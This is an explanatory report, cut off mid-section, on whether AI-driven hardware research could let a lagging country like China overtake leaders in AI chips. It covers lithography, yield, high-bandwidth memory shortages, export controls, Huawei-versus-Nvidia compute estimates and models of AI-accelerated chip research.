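# Could AI Produce Hardware Breakthroughs That Let a Lagging Country Leapfrog?

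## What would AI-driven leapfrogging in chips mean?

AI-driven leapfrogging in chips would mean that a country behind in making AI chips uses AI to find a better chip design, a better manufacturing method or a new kind of device, and so overtakes the leaders. Companies train and run AI models on these chips, so a country that cannot make or buy enough of them has less AI to work with. China is the usual example, though the same reasoning applies to any lagging country. It has capable chip designers, but American, Japanese and Dutch rules keep many of the most advanced chips and the best chipmaking machines out of its reach. A commentary in Fortune (2025) suggested that China might learn to make advanced AI chips anyway, because it has invested in several technologies that could take it past the state of the art.

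### From a design to a working chip

A chip is a circuit of billions of transistors, tiny electrical switches, on a piece of silicon that can be as small as a postage stamp. AI chips are specialised to do many simple multiplications at once. The American company Nvidia is their largest supplier, and analysts often measure AI computing capacity, or compute, in equivalents of one Nvidia model, the H100.

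A design firm such as Nvidia or Huawei decides what the chip should do, describes its logic in abstract form, and uses electronic design automation (EDA) software to turn the description into a physical layout. It often licenses standard blocks of circuitry instead of designing them itself. The factory that will make the chip, called the fab, supplies rules about what its process can print, which tie the design to that process from the start. The design firm then simulates the design, checks it for errors and uses formal proof to verify parts of the logic. Finally, it sends the finished files to the fab, a step called tape-out. Designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer, according to *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023), and the biggest design firms employ tens of thousands of people.

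A mask maker uses the files to produce photomasks, plates that work roughly like stencils and each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. Light bends on its way to the chip's surface, so engineers distort the pattern on the mask to compensate.

Chips are made on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. A deposition machine coats the wafer with a film, and another tool spreads a light-sensitive chemical on top. A lithography machine projects the mask's pattern onto that chemical with ultraviolet light. A developer washes part of the chemical away, and an etching machine removes the film where the chemical is gone. The fab also implants impurities that change how the silicon conducts, polishes the surface flat, and starts the next layer. The full process takes hundreds of steps. Since every step treats the entire wafer, the fab forms trillions of transistors together.

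Lithography determines how fine a chip's pattern can be. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced chips use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. A fab without EUV can still print very fine patterns by splitting one layer over several DUV exposures, but this adds steps and chances for error. Lin notes in *Beyond TSMC and EUV* that SMIC, China's largest fab company, is widely reported to have made its 7-nanometre chips with DUV tools. "7 nanometres" names a process node, a generation of manufacturing technology. The number no longer describes a real dimension on the chip, as it once did, but a smaller number still means denser and more efficient transistors.

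Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Small differences in the losses at each manufacturing step compound into large differences in yield. If a wafer goes through 500 steps and each ruins one chip in a thousand, about 61 percent of the chips survive (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61). If each step ruins two in a thousand, only about 37 percent do. According to Grunewald and Phenicie, Samsung's first 3-nanometre process reportedly started at a yield of 10 to 20 percent in 2022, while its Taiwanese rival TSMC reportedly reached 60 to 80 percent on a process of the same generation. Much of the difference between two such firms is tacit knowledge, which engineers pick up by practice and never fully write down. A 2022 article in the magazine Asterisk described this knowledge as crucial to success in the industry.

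The last stage is packaging. A separate plant, or a separate part of the same company, cuts the wafer into individual chips (dies), tests them and encloses the good ones. An AI chip has to fetch data very fast, so it is packaged beside several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), each a pile of memory dies with vertical wires running through them. In TSMC's method, CoWoS, the processor and memory sit on a thin layer of silicon that wires them together. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, explains that ordinary packaging cannot replace CoWoS because its connections are not dense enough. HBM is also hard to make. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, cited a Reuters report that the Chinese memory maker CXMT was about to start producing a recent type of HBM with only 20 to 30 percent of its chips working, compared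 with around 70 percent at SK Hynix in South Korea.

### Who holds each step

No country does all of this alone. The United States has 51 percent of the world's chip design and 47 percent of chipmaking equipment but only 10 percent of wafer fabrication, according to Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated, exposing bottlenecks* (2025). The table below uses finer categories to show the bottlenecks. Its 2024 shares come from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, and the older ones from Lin. The figure for advanced fabrication is an estimate by Epoch AI, and the names of the memory makers come from Grunewald and Phenicie.

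| Step | Main suppliers | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|
| EDA software | United States 96% | about 2021 |
| Advanced photomasks | Japan 53%, United States 40%, Taiwan 7% | about 2021 |
| Tools that apply the light-sensitive coating | Japan 96% | about 2021 |
| Lithography machines, all types | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% | 2024 |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) only | – |
| Deposition machines | United States 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% | 2024 |
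| Dry etching machines | United States 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% | 2024 |
| Fabrication at the most advanced nodes | TSMC (Taiwan) about 90% | 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | 2023 |

Export controls, which restrict sales of chips, chipmaking tools and design software to certain countries, focus on products that few companies can supply. The United States introduced its main controls on China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Japan and the Netherlands announced their own in 2023. Controls on EUV machines are hard to get around because only one company makes them and no other company knows how. If a product has dozens of makers, controlling it achieves little because the buyer can go elsewhere.

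The tools worth controlling are both scarce and hard to copy, so a concentrated market is not enough by itself. Japan had 88 percent of the market for robots that move wafers, by Lin's figures, but these machines are fairly simple and several other countries, including China, make them too. Lithography is the extreme case of a tool worth controlling. Between 2019 and 2024, Chinese firms gained ground in etching, deposition and polishing but almost none in lithography, which CSET called the critical chokepoint. Design relies on software and licensed circuit blocks, which travel more easily than a machine the size of a bus, and Lin expects it to be harder to control over the long term. If AI helps most with work that people can do on a computer, it helps most where the controls were already weakest.

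### Catch-up, leapfrog and national compute

A lagging country catches up when it narrows or closes the gap, usually by following the leader's path. A Chinese company that built a working EUV machine twenty years after ASML's early prototypes would be catching up. A country leapfrogs when it passes the leader by adopting a newer technology and skipping stages the leader went through, for example by finding a way to make excellent AI chips without EUV. Whether it leapfrogs also depends on how the leader responds. If an AI system discovers a technique that fabs everywhere can use within months, everyone's chips improve and the ranking of countries stays the same.

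People also slide from "a better chip" to "more compute", and these come apart. What a country adds in a year is roughly

**compute added = wafers × working chips per wafer × performance per chip.**

The middle term is the number of chips that fit on a wafer, times the share that work, times the share that survive packaging. Epoch AI uses this relation in reverse to calculate how many wafers were used from the number of chips sold.

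Suppose a hypothetical country processes 100,000 wafers a year, each with room for 60 chips, and half of the chips work. Ignoring packaging losses, it gets 3 million chips. If each counts as one unit of performance, that is 3 million units of compute. An AI system then finds a design that is 50 percent faster but harder to manufacture, and the yield falls from 50 to 30 percent. The country now gets 1.8 million chips at 1.5 units each, or 2.7 million units, so the much better chip leaves it with 10 percent less compute.

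Memory can reverse the result. Suppose each chip needs five stacks of HBM and the country can obtain 5 million stacks a year. It can then finish only 1 million chips with either design. The old design gives 1 million units of computing power and the new one 1.5 million. The new design's poor yield does no harm, because the fab was already making more processors than the country had memory for. This assumes that the faster chip can run at full speed with the same memory, which it often cannot, because a processor gains nothing from its speed while it waits for data. The value of a discovery therefore depends on which input is scarce. Processors were not the scarce input in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips, all American, used over 90 percent of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity that year but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor output. Epoch AI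 also found that HBM is the binding limit for Huawei in the near term. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company made HBM in volume as of November 2026.

Electric power also limits how many chips a data centre can run, so when the supply is fixed, performance per megawatt matters more than performance per chip. Nvidia claims a 5.4-fold gain in performance per megawatt from one generation to the next.

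A claim like Nvidia's is also a reminder that the leader keeps advancing. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, considers a deliberately generous case in which Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and 4 million in 2027. Even then, the total computing power of Huawei's yearly output falls from about 5 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent. These figures count only new chips, so a country that matched the leader's production tomorrow would still own fewer chips for years, until the leader's older ones wore out or were no longer worth the electricity to run.

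### Three routes by which AI could help

AI could find **better designs for an existing process**, which the country could make with the fabs and machines it already has. This is the quickest route because it requires no new tools, and past gains suggest there is room for improvement. Nvidia has estimated that over a decade, changes in chip architecture made its chips 400 times better at running AI models, while smaller transistors contributed a factor of 2.5. Much of the 400 came from calculating with shorter, less precise numbers, which can't be shortened indefinitely. A rough estimate cited by Grunewald and Phenicie, which holds precision fixed, gives factors of 7.2 for architecture and 4.9 for transistors. However, the leader can run the same kind of search and make the resulting chips on a better process.

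**Better manufacturing with existing tools** is another possibility. AI might tune the settings of hundreds of steps, trace defects to their cause or correct masks more accurately, so that a fab gets more good chips from the machines it already owns. A lagging fab has more to gain from this because yield cannot exceed 100 percent. A fab at 25 percent could at most quadruple its output of working chips, while one at 80 percent could add at most a quarter. If CXMT went from its reported yield to that of SK Hynix, it would get between 2.3 and 3.5 times as much working memory from the same wafers. But because of the same limit, higher yield alone can only bring a country level with the leader on a given process. Better control could contribute to more than catching up if it let a fab use DUV machines for patterns that today need EUV.

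The remaining route is **a new kind of tool or device**, such as a different way of printing patterns or a chip that computes with something other than conventional silicon transistors. This route has no such ceiling, and it is the most natural path to a leapfrog in the strict sense because it could make the leader's best machines irrelevant. It is also the most demanding route, because a new device may need its own design software, materials and packaging, and neither the leading country nor the lagging one yet has the tacit knowledge to make it at a decent yield.

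The outcome of all three routes depends on what economists call returns to research, meaning how many times a technology's performance doubles when research effort doubles. AI that multiplies research effort tenfold does little in a field where returns have become low.

### What "unlikely" and "high impact" would have to mean

The common judgement that AI-driven leapfrogging is unlikely but would matter greatly is too vague to test without a specific event and date. For instance, leapfrogging could mean that by the end of 2035, a country that is now behind adds more AI compute in a year than the leading country, mainly because of technology that AI helped to find. For that to happen, AI has to produce a large enough advance, the lagging country has to use it first, the advance has to reach volume production without memory or power limits cancelling the gain, and the leader has to be slow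 to copy it. If each of these had a 40 percent chance, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of all four would be under 3 percent.

Multiplying the probabilities of the four conditions in this way can make leapfrogging seem less likely than it is. The conditions are not independent, since AI good enough to find the advance might also speed up its manufacture, and there are three routes to try. It is also possible to overstate AI's contribution, because a lagging country may gain ground through money, patience and ordinary engineering. AI should get credit only for what it adds to these.

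A breakthrough is "high impact" if it produces a lasting gain in national compute that is large relative to what the leader has, so a laboratory record alone is not enough. A lead of six months before everyone else adopts the method would change little. A lead of several years could grow through the chip technology loop, in which AI improves chips and better chips make AI more capable, and export controls would then restrict machines that no longer determined who was ahead. Lesser outcomes count too. A country that went from 4 percent of the leader's yearly compute to 20 percent would still be behind, but its compute relative to the leader's would have grown fivefold, which is much easier to achieve than first place.

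## How far behind is China in making AI chips?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips, and each will do roughly a seventh as much arithmetic. Export controls contribute to both shortfalls by keeping the best lithography machines from Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, and foreign high-bandwidth memory from Huawei.

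### Lithography

The most advanced lithography machines that Chinese fabs can legally buy are immersion DUV scanners, which print finer patterns than ordinary DUV machines because a layer of water sits between the lens and the wafer. ASML has nearly the whole market. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported that a little-known state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, began mass-producing a Chinese version in July 2026. The plan was to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered the first five by the end of July and that Chinese fabs were testing them.

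ASML expects to ship 130 immersion machines in 2026 and to raise its capacity by 30 percent in 2027, according to ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). If both companies keep to their plans, ASML will still make more than eight machines for each of Aishengna's. The Chinese scanner still contains some critical Japanese parts, and the source who described the programme said it was far from matching ASML's models. Analysts at JP Morgan added that a fab needs accurate alignment, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers, which a handful of new machines cannot yet demonstrate. China also depends on foreign suppliers for the light-sensitive chemical, as Chinese companies have under 1 percent of the market for the type that immersion scanners use. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) estimates that the first viable domestic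 scanner for 7-nanometre chips could arrive as late as 2038.

EUV is further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype EUV machine, but that it remained years from production. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) says the machine had still made no chips by August 2026. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cited reports that Huawei had a much more ambitious schedule, aiming for 5-nanometre production with EUV by 2026 and volume manufacturing by 2027.

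In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype of one critical component, the EUV light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reported an output of 15 watts, while the sources in ASML's production machines deliver at least 250. The chemical on the wafer needs a certain dose of light, and less than 1 percent of the source's energy reaches it. With a sixteenth of the power, each exposure takes about sixteen times as long.

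Langdao Silex promises a commercial product in three to five years. The experts cited in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in South Korea, suspects that such announcements are partly an attempt to get export controls lifted. He recalled an earlier Chinese claim to have developed a DUV machine and said he had not yet heard of it in mass production. Epoch AI expects China to have its own advanced lithography machines sometime after 2030. A decade may prove too pessimistic, but little public evidence suggests that Chinese EUV machines will be used in volume production before the early 2030s.

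### How SMIC manages without EUV

One immersion exposure prints patterns fine enough for a 28-nanometre process. To get to 7 nanometres with repeated exposures, SMIC might print every second line of a dense layer, etch those lines, coat the wafer again and print the missing lines in the gaps. The new lines have to land within a few nanometres of the right place, or the circuit fails. Exposing a layer four times also takes four times as much scanner time as exposing it once, so SMIC needs more scanners than a fab with EUV to make the same number of wafers, and it has fewer places to buy them.

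China's chipmaking is respectable but well behind the frontier. SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia will use for its next generation of chips, Rubin, fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense through 2030, because SMIC's next process should increase density by only about 20 percent and TSMC is improving too.

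Yield is a bigger problem for AI chips than for most others. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cited reports that fewer than half of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips worked, against 90 percent at TSMC. These figures depend heavily on the size of the chip, because a large die is more likely to catch a defect. If defects fall evenly across the wafer, then

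**yield = e^(−D × A),**

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI takes a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres and assumes that 70 percent of them work. This implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that rate only 12 percent of dies would work at 800 square millimetres, which is near the largest size that a lithography machine can print.

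Huawei has responded to the problem by using smaller dies. Its main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, joined two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of which reportedly came from TSMC wafers that Huawei had bought through a shell company. The 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, depends much more on SMIC and joins two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. At the defect rate above, 35 percent of the smaller dies would work, compared with 18 percent of the larger ones. SMIC would therefore get about twice as much working silicon from each wafer, but each finished chip has 40 percent less silicon to compute with.

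### Huawei's chips and their memory

That loss shows in the specifications. The table's figures for the 950DT, the version of the 950 with the fastest memory, come from Epoch AI. The rest come from Blablová and Rahman.

| Chip | Year | Arithmetic (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 0.76 | 3.2 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 2.5 | 8 |
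| Huawei Ascend 950DT | late 2026 (planned) | 0.5 | 4 |

By this measure Huawei's new chip, the 950DT, is slower than its old one, the 910C. The comparison is a little unfair to the 950DT because its score is for 8-bit numbers. The 910C does not handle these natively, so its score is for 16-bit numbers, which take more work. With 4-bit numbers, the shortest format in common use, the B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950. Epoch AI expects this gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. The first Huawei chip that should come close to Nvidia's B200, released in late 2024, is due in late 2028.

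Huawei's chips lag less per dollar than per chip. If a 950DT sells for about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, and a B300 for $40,000, Nvidia offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar and the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei also compensates by wiring more chips together. Its CloudMatrix system links 384, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and a Huawei system with 8,192 was due at the end of 2026. However, larger systems use more power, and their chips spend more time exchanging data. Huawei's software is a further handicap. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia.

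At present, memory limits Huawei's output more than any of this. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026. Half of them, 750,000, will use a slower kind of memory than HBM that Chinese factories can supply. Another 430,000 will use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled before American controls took effect or that smugglers brought in during 2025. About 80,000 will use HBM smuggled in 2026, and the remaining 240,000 will use Chinese HBM. That last figure may be too high, given Downing's report that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume in November.

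The stockpile should run out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese customers already want more chips than Huawei can make, so the company has put off selling them abroad, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

### Where China is strong

China's chipmaking equipment is strongest in etching and deposition. Chinese toolmakers now outsell the American company KLA in both, according to James, but KLA mainly sells inspection equipment. China's share of the world market for etching and deposition tools was still small in 2024. Even so, these tools suit SMIC's needs, because each additional exposure requires more etching and deposition.

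China is even stronger in packaging. Foreign chip companies have sent this work to Chinese firms such as JCET for decades. The memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding, which joins two pieces of silicon directly, copper pad to copper pad. Huawei hopes to stack processor dies the same way to get around SMIC's limits, though the first Ascend chip built this way is not due until 2030. Export controls don't cover most of the necessary machines, and Chinese companies are buying them. Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, got about 27 percent of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent by the fourth quarter. Yield will be the hard part, because a stack of two processor dies works only if both dies are good. Such a stack also traps more heat than a stack of memory does.

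### How much compute China has

Huawei's production is only part of China's supply, because Chinese companies also import chips, smuggle them and rent them abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to estimate that, since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips China makes itself. The American share rose to 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the data (何 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). The report also puts China's share of the world's AI chips at 18 percent by number, so the average chip in China is a little over half as powerful as the world average.

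This difference between chips and compute explains much of the disagreement in published figures. CSIS estimated that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. Epoch AI's shares imply seven to one. CSIS counted chips, and more than half of China's were Nvidia models designed with reduced performance to comply with export controls. CSIS also left out smuggled chips and relied partly on expected deliveries, some of which were in doubt after Washington imposed a licence requirement in April 2025.

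Smuggling makes it hard to estimate China's total AI compute. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. The estimate covers only chips physically moved into China, not those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented compute at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

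CSIS argued that national totals matter less than whether one Chinese laboratory can gather enough chips to match the largest American training runs, which then used about 100,000. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, gives some indication of China's progress towards that scale. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that it had about 113,000 Ascend chips in operation, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images, estimated the buildings' power capacity from the heat the units could remove, and calculated how many chips that power could run.

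China has therefore reached CSIS's threshold by number of chips, but the largest AI data centres have grown since CSIS set it. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger. Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

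### Is the gap closing?

In mid-2025 China seemed to be catching up. Blablová and Rahman found that the best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018 but only three times as fast by 2025. Memory bandwidth was growing by 24 percent a year in Chinese chips and 13 percent elsewhere, so they thought the next generation might bring parity. But China's 950DT has half the bandwidth of the B300, and Nvidia's Rubin will have more than five times as much as the 950DT. The earlier progress also relied a good deal on dies from TSMC and memory from Korea. Even in 2025 Blablová and Rahman did not expect China to pull ahead, because of its weaknesses in manufacturing and software.

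The better argument that China will catch up is about volume. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to go from 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Huawei's chip production nearly doubled in 2026, and in September it announced a faster schedule for its next chips (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). Huawei's software should improve as Chinese AI companies use it and report problems. China also has plenty of electricity for data centres. Forecasters may also have been too cautious. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put commercial-scale Chinese immersion lithography in the mid-2030s, and a month later news broke that Aishengna had started production. That forecast could still be right, because five machines a year is not commercial scale.

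Nvidia's suppliers are also expanding, from a much larger base. In a deliberately optimistic scenario, Epoch AI assumes that China increases its wafers for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) eighteenfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at least 13 times its 2026 output but still only 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) is more pessimistic about Huawei, calculating that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's output.

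Both sides are partly right, because China can make more of what it used to import while its share of the world's compute stays flat. Ordinary progress seems unlikely to close the gap before 2030. American trade policy could change China's position faster than its own factories can. CFR estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more AI compute than it could produce domestically in a single year until 2028 or 2029.

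### What a breakthrough would have to replace

Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia's output of computing power in 2028 will be about a hundred times Huawei's if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM. Nvidia would have about 11 times as much usable HBM, and its chips would do about 9 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte of it.

The ninefold difference is the part that a discovery could most directly reduce. Better circuit designs would help, and so would fewer defects, which would make larger dies practical for Huawei. If SMIC halved the defect rate in the earlier example, the yield of an 800-square-millimetre die would rise from 12 to 35 percent. Finer patterning would also help, whether from a Chinese EUV machine or a method that doesn't use EUV. But greater density alone would help less than the attention to EUV suggests. If SMIC matched TSMC's transistor density, performance rose in proportion and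 nothing else changed, Huawei's output in 2026 would rise from just under 4 percent of Nvidia's to just under 8 percent. The gain from EUV would be larger than this, because SMIC would also need fewer exposures and would probably lose fewer chips.

The elevenfold gap in memory is mainly one of volume. Three companies outside China already know how to make HBM, and CXMT needs wafers, machines and practice more than a new idea, although AI could shorten the practice by helping to raise yield. The same goes for immersion scanners once Aishengna's design proves reliable. Even if a discovery closed the whole ninefold gap in arithmetic, Huawei would still be at about an eleventh of Nvidia's output.

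Another possibility is a discovery that makes HBM less necessary, such as an AI model or a chip that moves less data. Epoch AI points out that such advances in AI models would relieve Nvidia's memory shortage too. They would help China catch up only if they helped Huawei more than Nvidia, for example by getting good performance from the DUV-printed transistors and ordinary memory that Chinese factories already make in quantity.

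## How much could AI speed up hardware research?

AI may multiply the thinking that goes into chip research, but chip progress is unlikely to speed up by as much. Improvements get harder to find, and researchers have to test many of them by making something and measuring it. Even a proven improvement adds no compute until a fab makes chips that use it.

### Three feedback loops

Most discussion of the subject starts from *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought, a research institute in Oxford. The paper describes three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI.

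In the software loop, AI finds better training methods and data, which produce a more capable AI that finds further improvements. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the thinking at companies like Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Existing factories then make better chips, which are used to train and run better AI, and that AI improves the chips further. In the chip production loop, AI and robots also mine the materials and build and run the factories, so the number of chips grows as well as their quality.

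Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, because it happens entirely on computers and AI companies have plenty of data about their own work. Chip research is harder to automate because its tasks are more varied, much of its knowledge is tacit, and its experiments happen in the physical world. Chip production comes last because it needs advanced robots, which have improved slowly.

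The delays get longer in the same order, as the table shows. A loop "accelerates" if each AI advance takes less time than the one before.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates on its own | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model (about 3 months) | about 50% | about 10^12 |
| Chip technology | Bringing new technology into fabs and making the chips (many months) | about 65% | about 10^6 |
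| Chip production | Building new fabs (years) | about 80% | about 10^5 with energy captured on Earth |

Forethought calls these estimates very rough. They apply once AI does all the research in a loop, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation. Loops also reinforce each other, so Forethought gives software and chip technology together a 75 percent chance of accelerating.

All three routes to a leapfrog (better designs, better manufacturing and new devices) belong mainly to the chip technology loop, but the software loop could supply the researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI alone has enough compute to do the work of between 2 million and 200 million human researchers, if AI matched human experts and cost no more to run than today's models.

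### Why returns above one mean acceleration

Progress would jump when AI first took over chip research, simply because there would be so many more researchers. To see whether it would then keep getting faster, Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation. They apply it to software, but it works the same way for chips:

**dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ**

A is the level of the technology, for example how much arithmetic a chip does per dollar, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. E is research effort. The exponent λ describes how much faster progress gets when effort increases, and it falls below 1 if researchers mostly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

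**growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β**

For steady growth, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. Each doubling of research effort therefore supports λ/β doublings of the technology. This ratio, usually written r, is called the returns to research.

Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.4, so r is 2.5. If a fixed number of people do the research, each doubling of chip performance takes about a third longer than the last (2^0.4 ≈ 1.32). Now suppose AI does all the research. When chips do twice as much per dollar, the same money runs twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), or A^0.6, so it rises by about half with each doubling. If the first doubling takes 24 months, the next three take about 16, 10 and 7 months.

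With β at 2 and r at 0.5, the same loop slows down. The doublings take 24 months, then 48, then 96, because the problems get harder faster than the AI workforce grows. Progress accelerates only when r is above 1, and r can't stay above 1 forever because it has to fall as a technology nears its physical limits.

A feedback loop whose gains shrink each round could still matter to a lagging country, because one large jump in chip performance might change its position if the leader did not make the same jump.

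### What the history of chips suggests

Economists often use chips as an example of ideas getting harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed that research effort on semiconductors had risen 18-fold since 1971. The extra effort only sustained Moore's law, the trend of transistor counts per chip doubling about every two years. Each researcher therefore contributed about an eighteenth as much percentage growth at the end of the period as at the start.

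The same history also implies high returns to research. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* notes that the number of transistors on a chip grew about a million-fold between 1971 and 2011. That is about 20 doublings, while the 18-fold rise in research is just over four, so transistor counts doubled nearly five times for each doubling of research. This is compatible with chip research needing ever more people, because their number grew far more slowly than the chips improved.

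Forethought likewise puts the historical figure at about five doublings of performance per dollar for each doubling of hardware research. 80,000 Hours calculates a lower figure from Bloom's estimate that β is 0.4 for productivity in the semiconductor industry, which means that doubling research raises productivity 5.6-fold, or by 2.5 doublings. The two figures are easy to confuse because one is a roughly fivefold increase and the other is five doublings, which is a 32-fold increase.

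In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) adjust the historical figure of five doublings several times before estimating a 65 percent chance of acceleration. The historical figure counts all spending on hardware research, including equipment, but AI would supply only the thinking. They assume thinking makes up 60 percent of the total, which lowers r from 5 to 3. They then double it to 6, because better chips allow companies to train more capable AI researchers as well as run more of them. Next they reduce it to about 4 because the easiest improvements are gone, and lower it further by an unstated amount because many experts believe today's chips are approaching fundamental limits. They conclude that r is still comfortably above 1.

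The result depends heavily on the starting value of r. If r starts at 2.5 instead of 5, the same steps bring it to 2 before the last, unstated reduction. Without the bonus for more capable researchers, it is 1, exactly on the dividing line. A 65 percent chance seems defensible on these numbers, but the historical evidence supports it less firmly than "five doublings" suggests.

### How much room is left

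Forethought's six orders of magnitude, a factor of a million, is an estimate of how much more arithmetic chips could do with the same energy. According to Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a good chip now does about 10^13 operations per joule. The theoretical maximum comes from Landauer's limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit of information, which allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a maximum of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, about 3 million times today's level. Computers that avoided erasing information could in principle exceed this maximum.

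Ordinary silicon chips would stop improving much sooner. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that these chips could become 50 to 1,000 times more energy-efficient. CMOS is the type of silicon circuit in nearly all of today's processors. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimates that transistors will probably stop shrinking by the time their key dimensions reach 0.7 nanometres, about the width of three silicon atoms.

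Forethought uses a figure of about 200-fold for the remaining room to improve silicon's energy efficiency, or between seven and eight doublings. If each doubling of research brought five doublings of efficiency, tripling research would use up all of that room. Performance per dollar has somewhat more room, because chips can also get cheaper to make. Still, returns to silicon research cannot stay at their historical level for long, and they will probably fall well before silicon reaches its limit.

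This would help a lagging country, because the leader would reach the limit first and slow down, giving others time to catch up. To pass the leader at that point, a country would need a different kind of device.

### The time round the loop

The growth equation treats progress as continuous, as if every improvement went to work at once. In practice, an AI system that helps to design a better chip gains nothing from it until someone has made the chip and installed it in a data centre. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, therefore models progress as a series of rounds. He calls the length of a round the generation time. The pace of improvement depends on this time as well as on the gain:

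**doubling time = generation time ÷ doublings gained per round**

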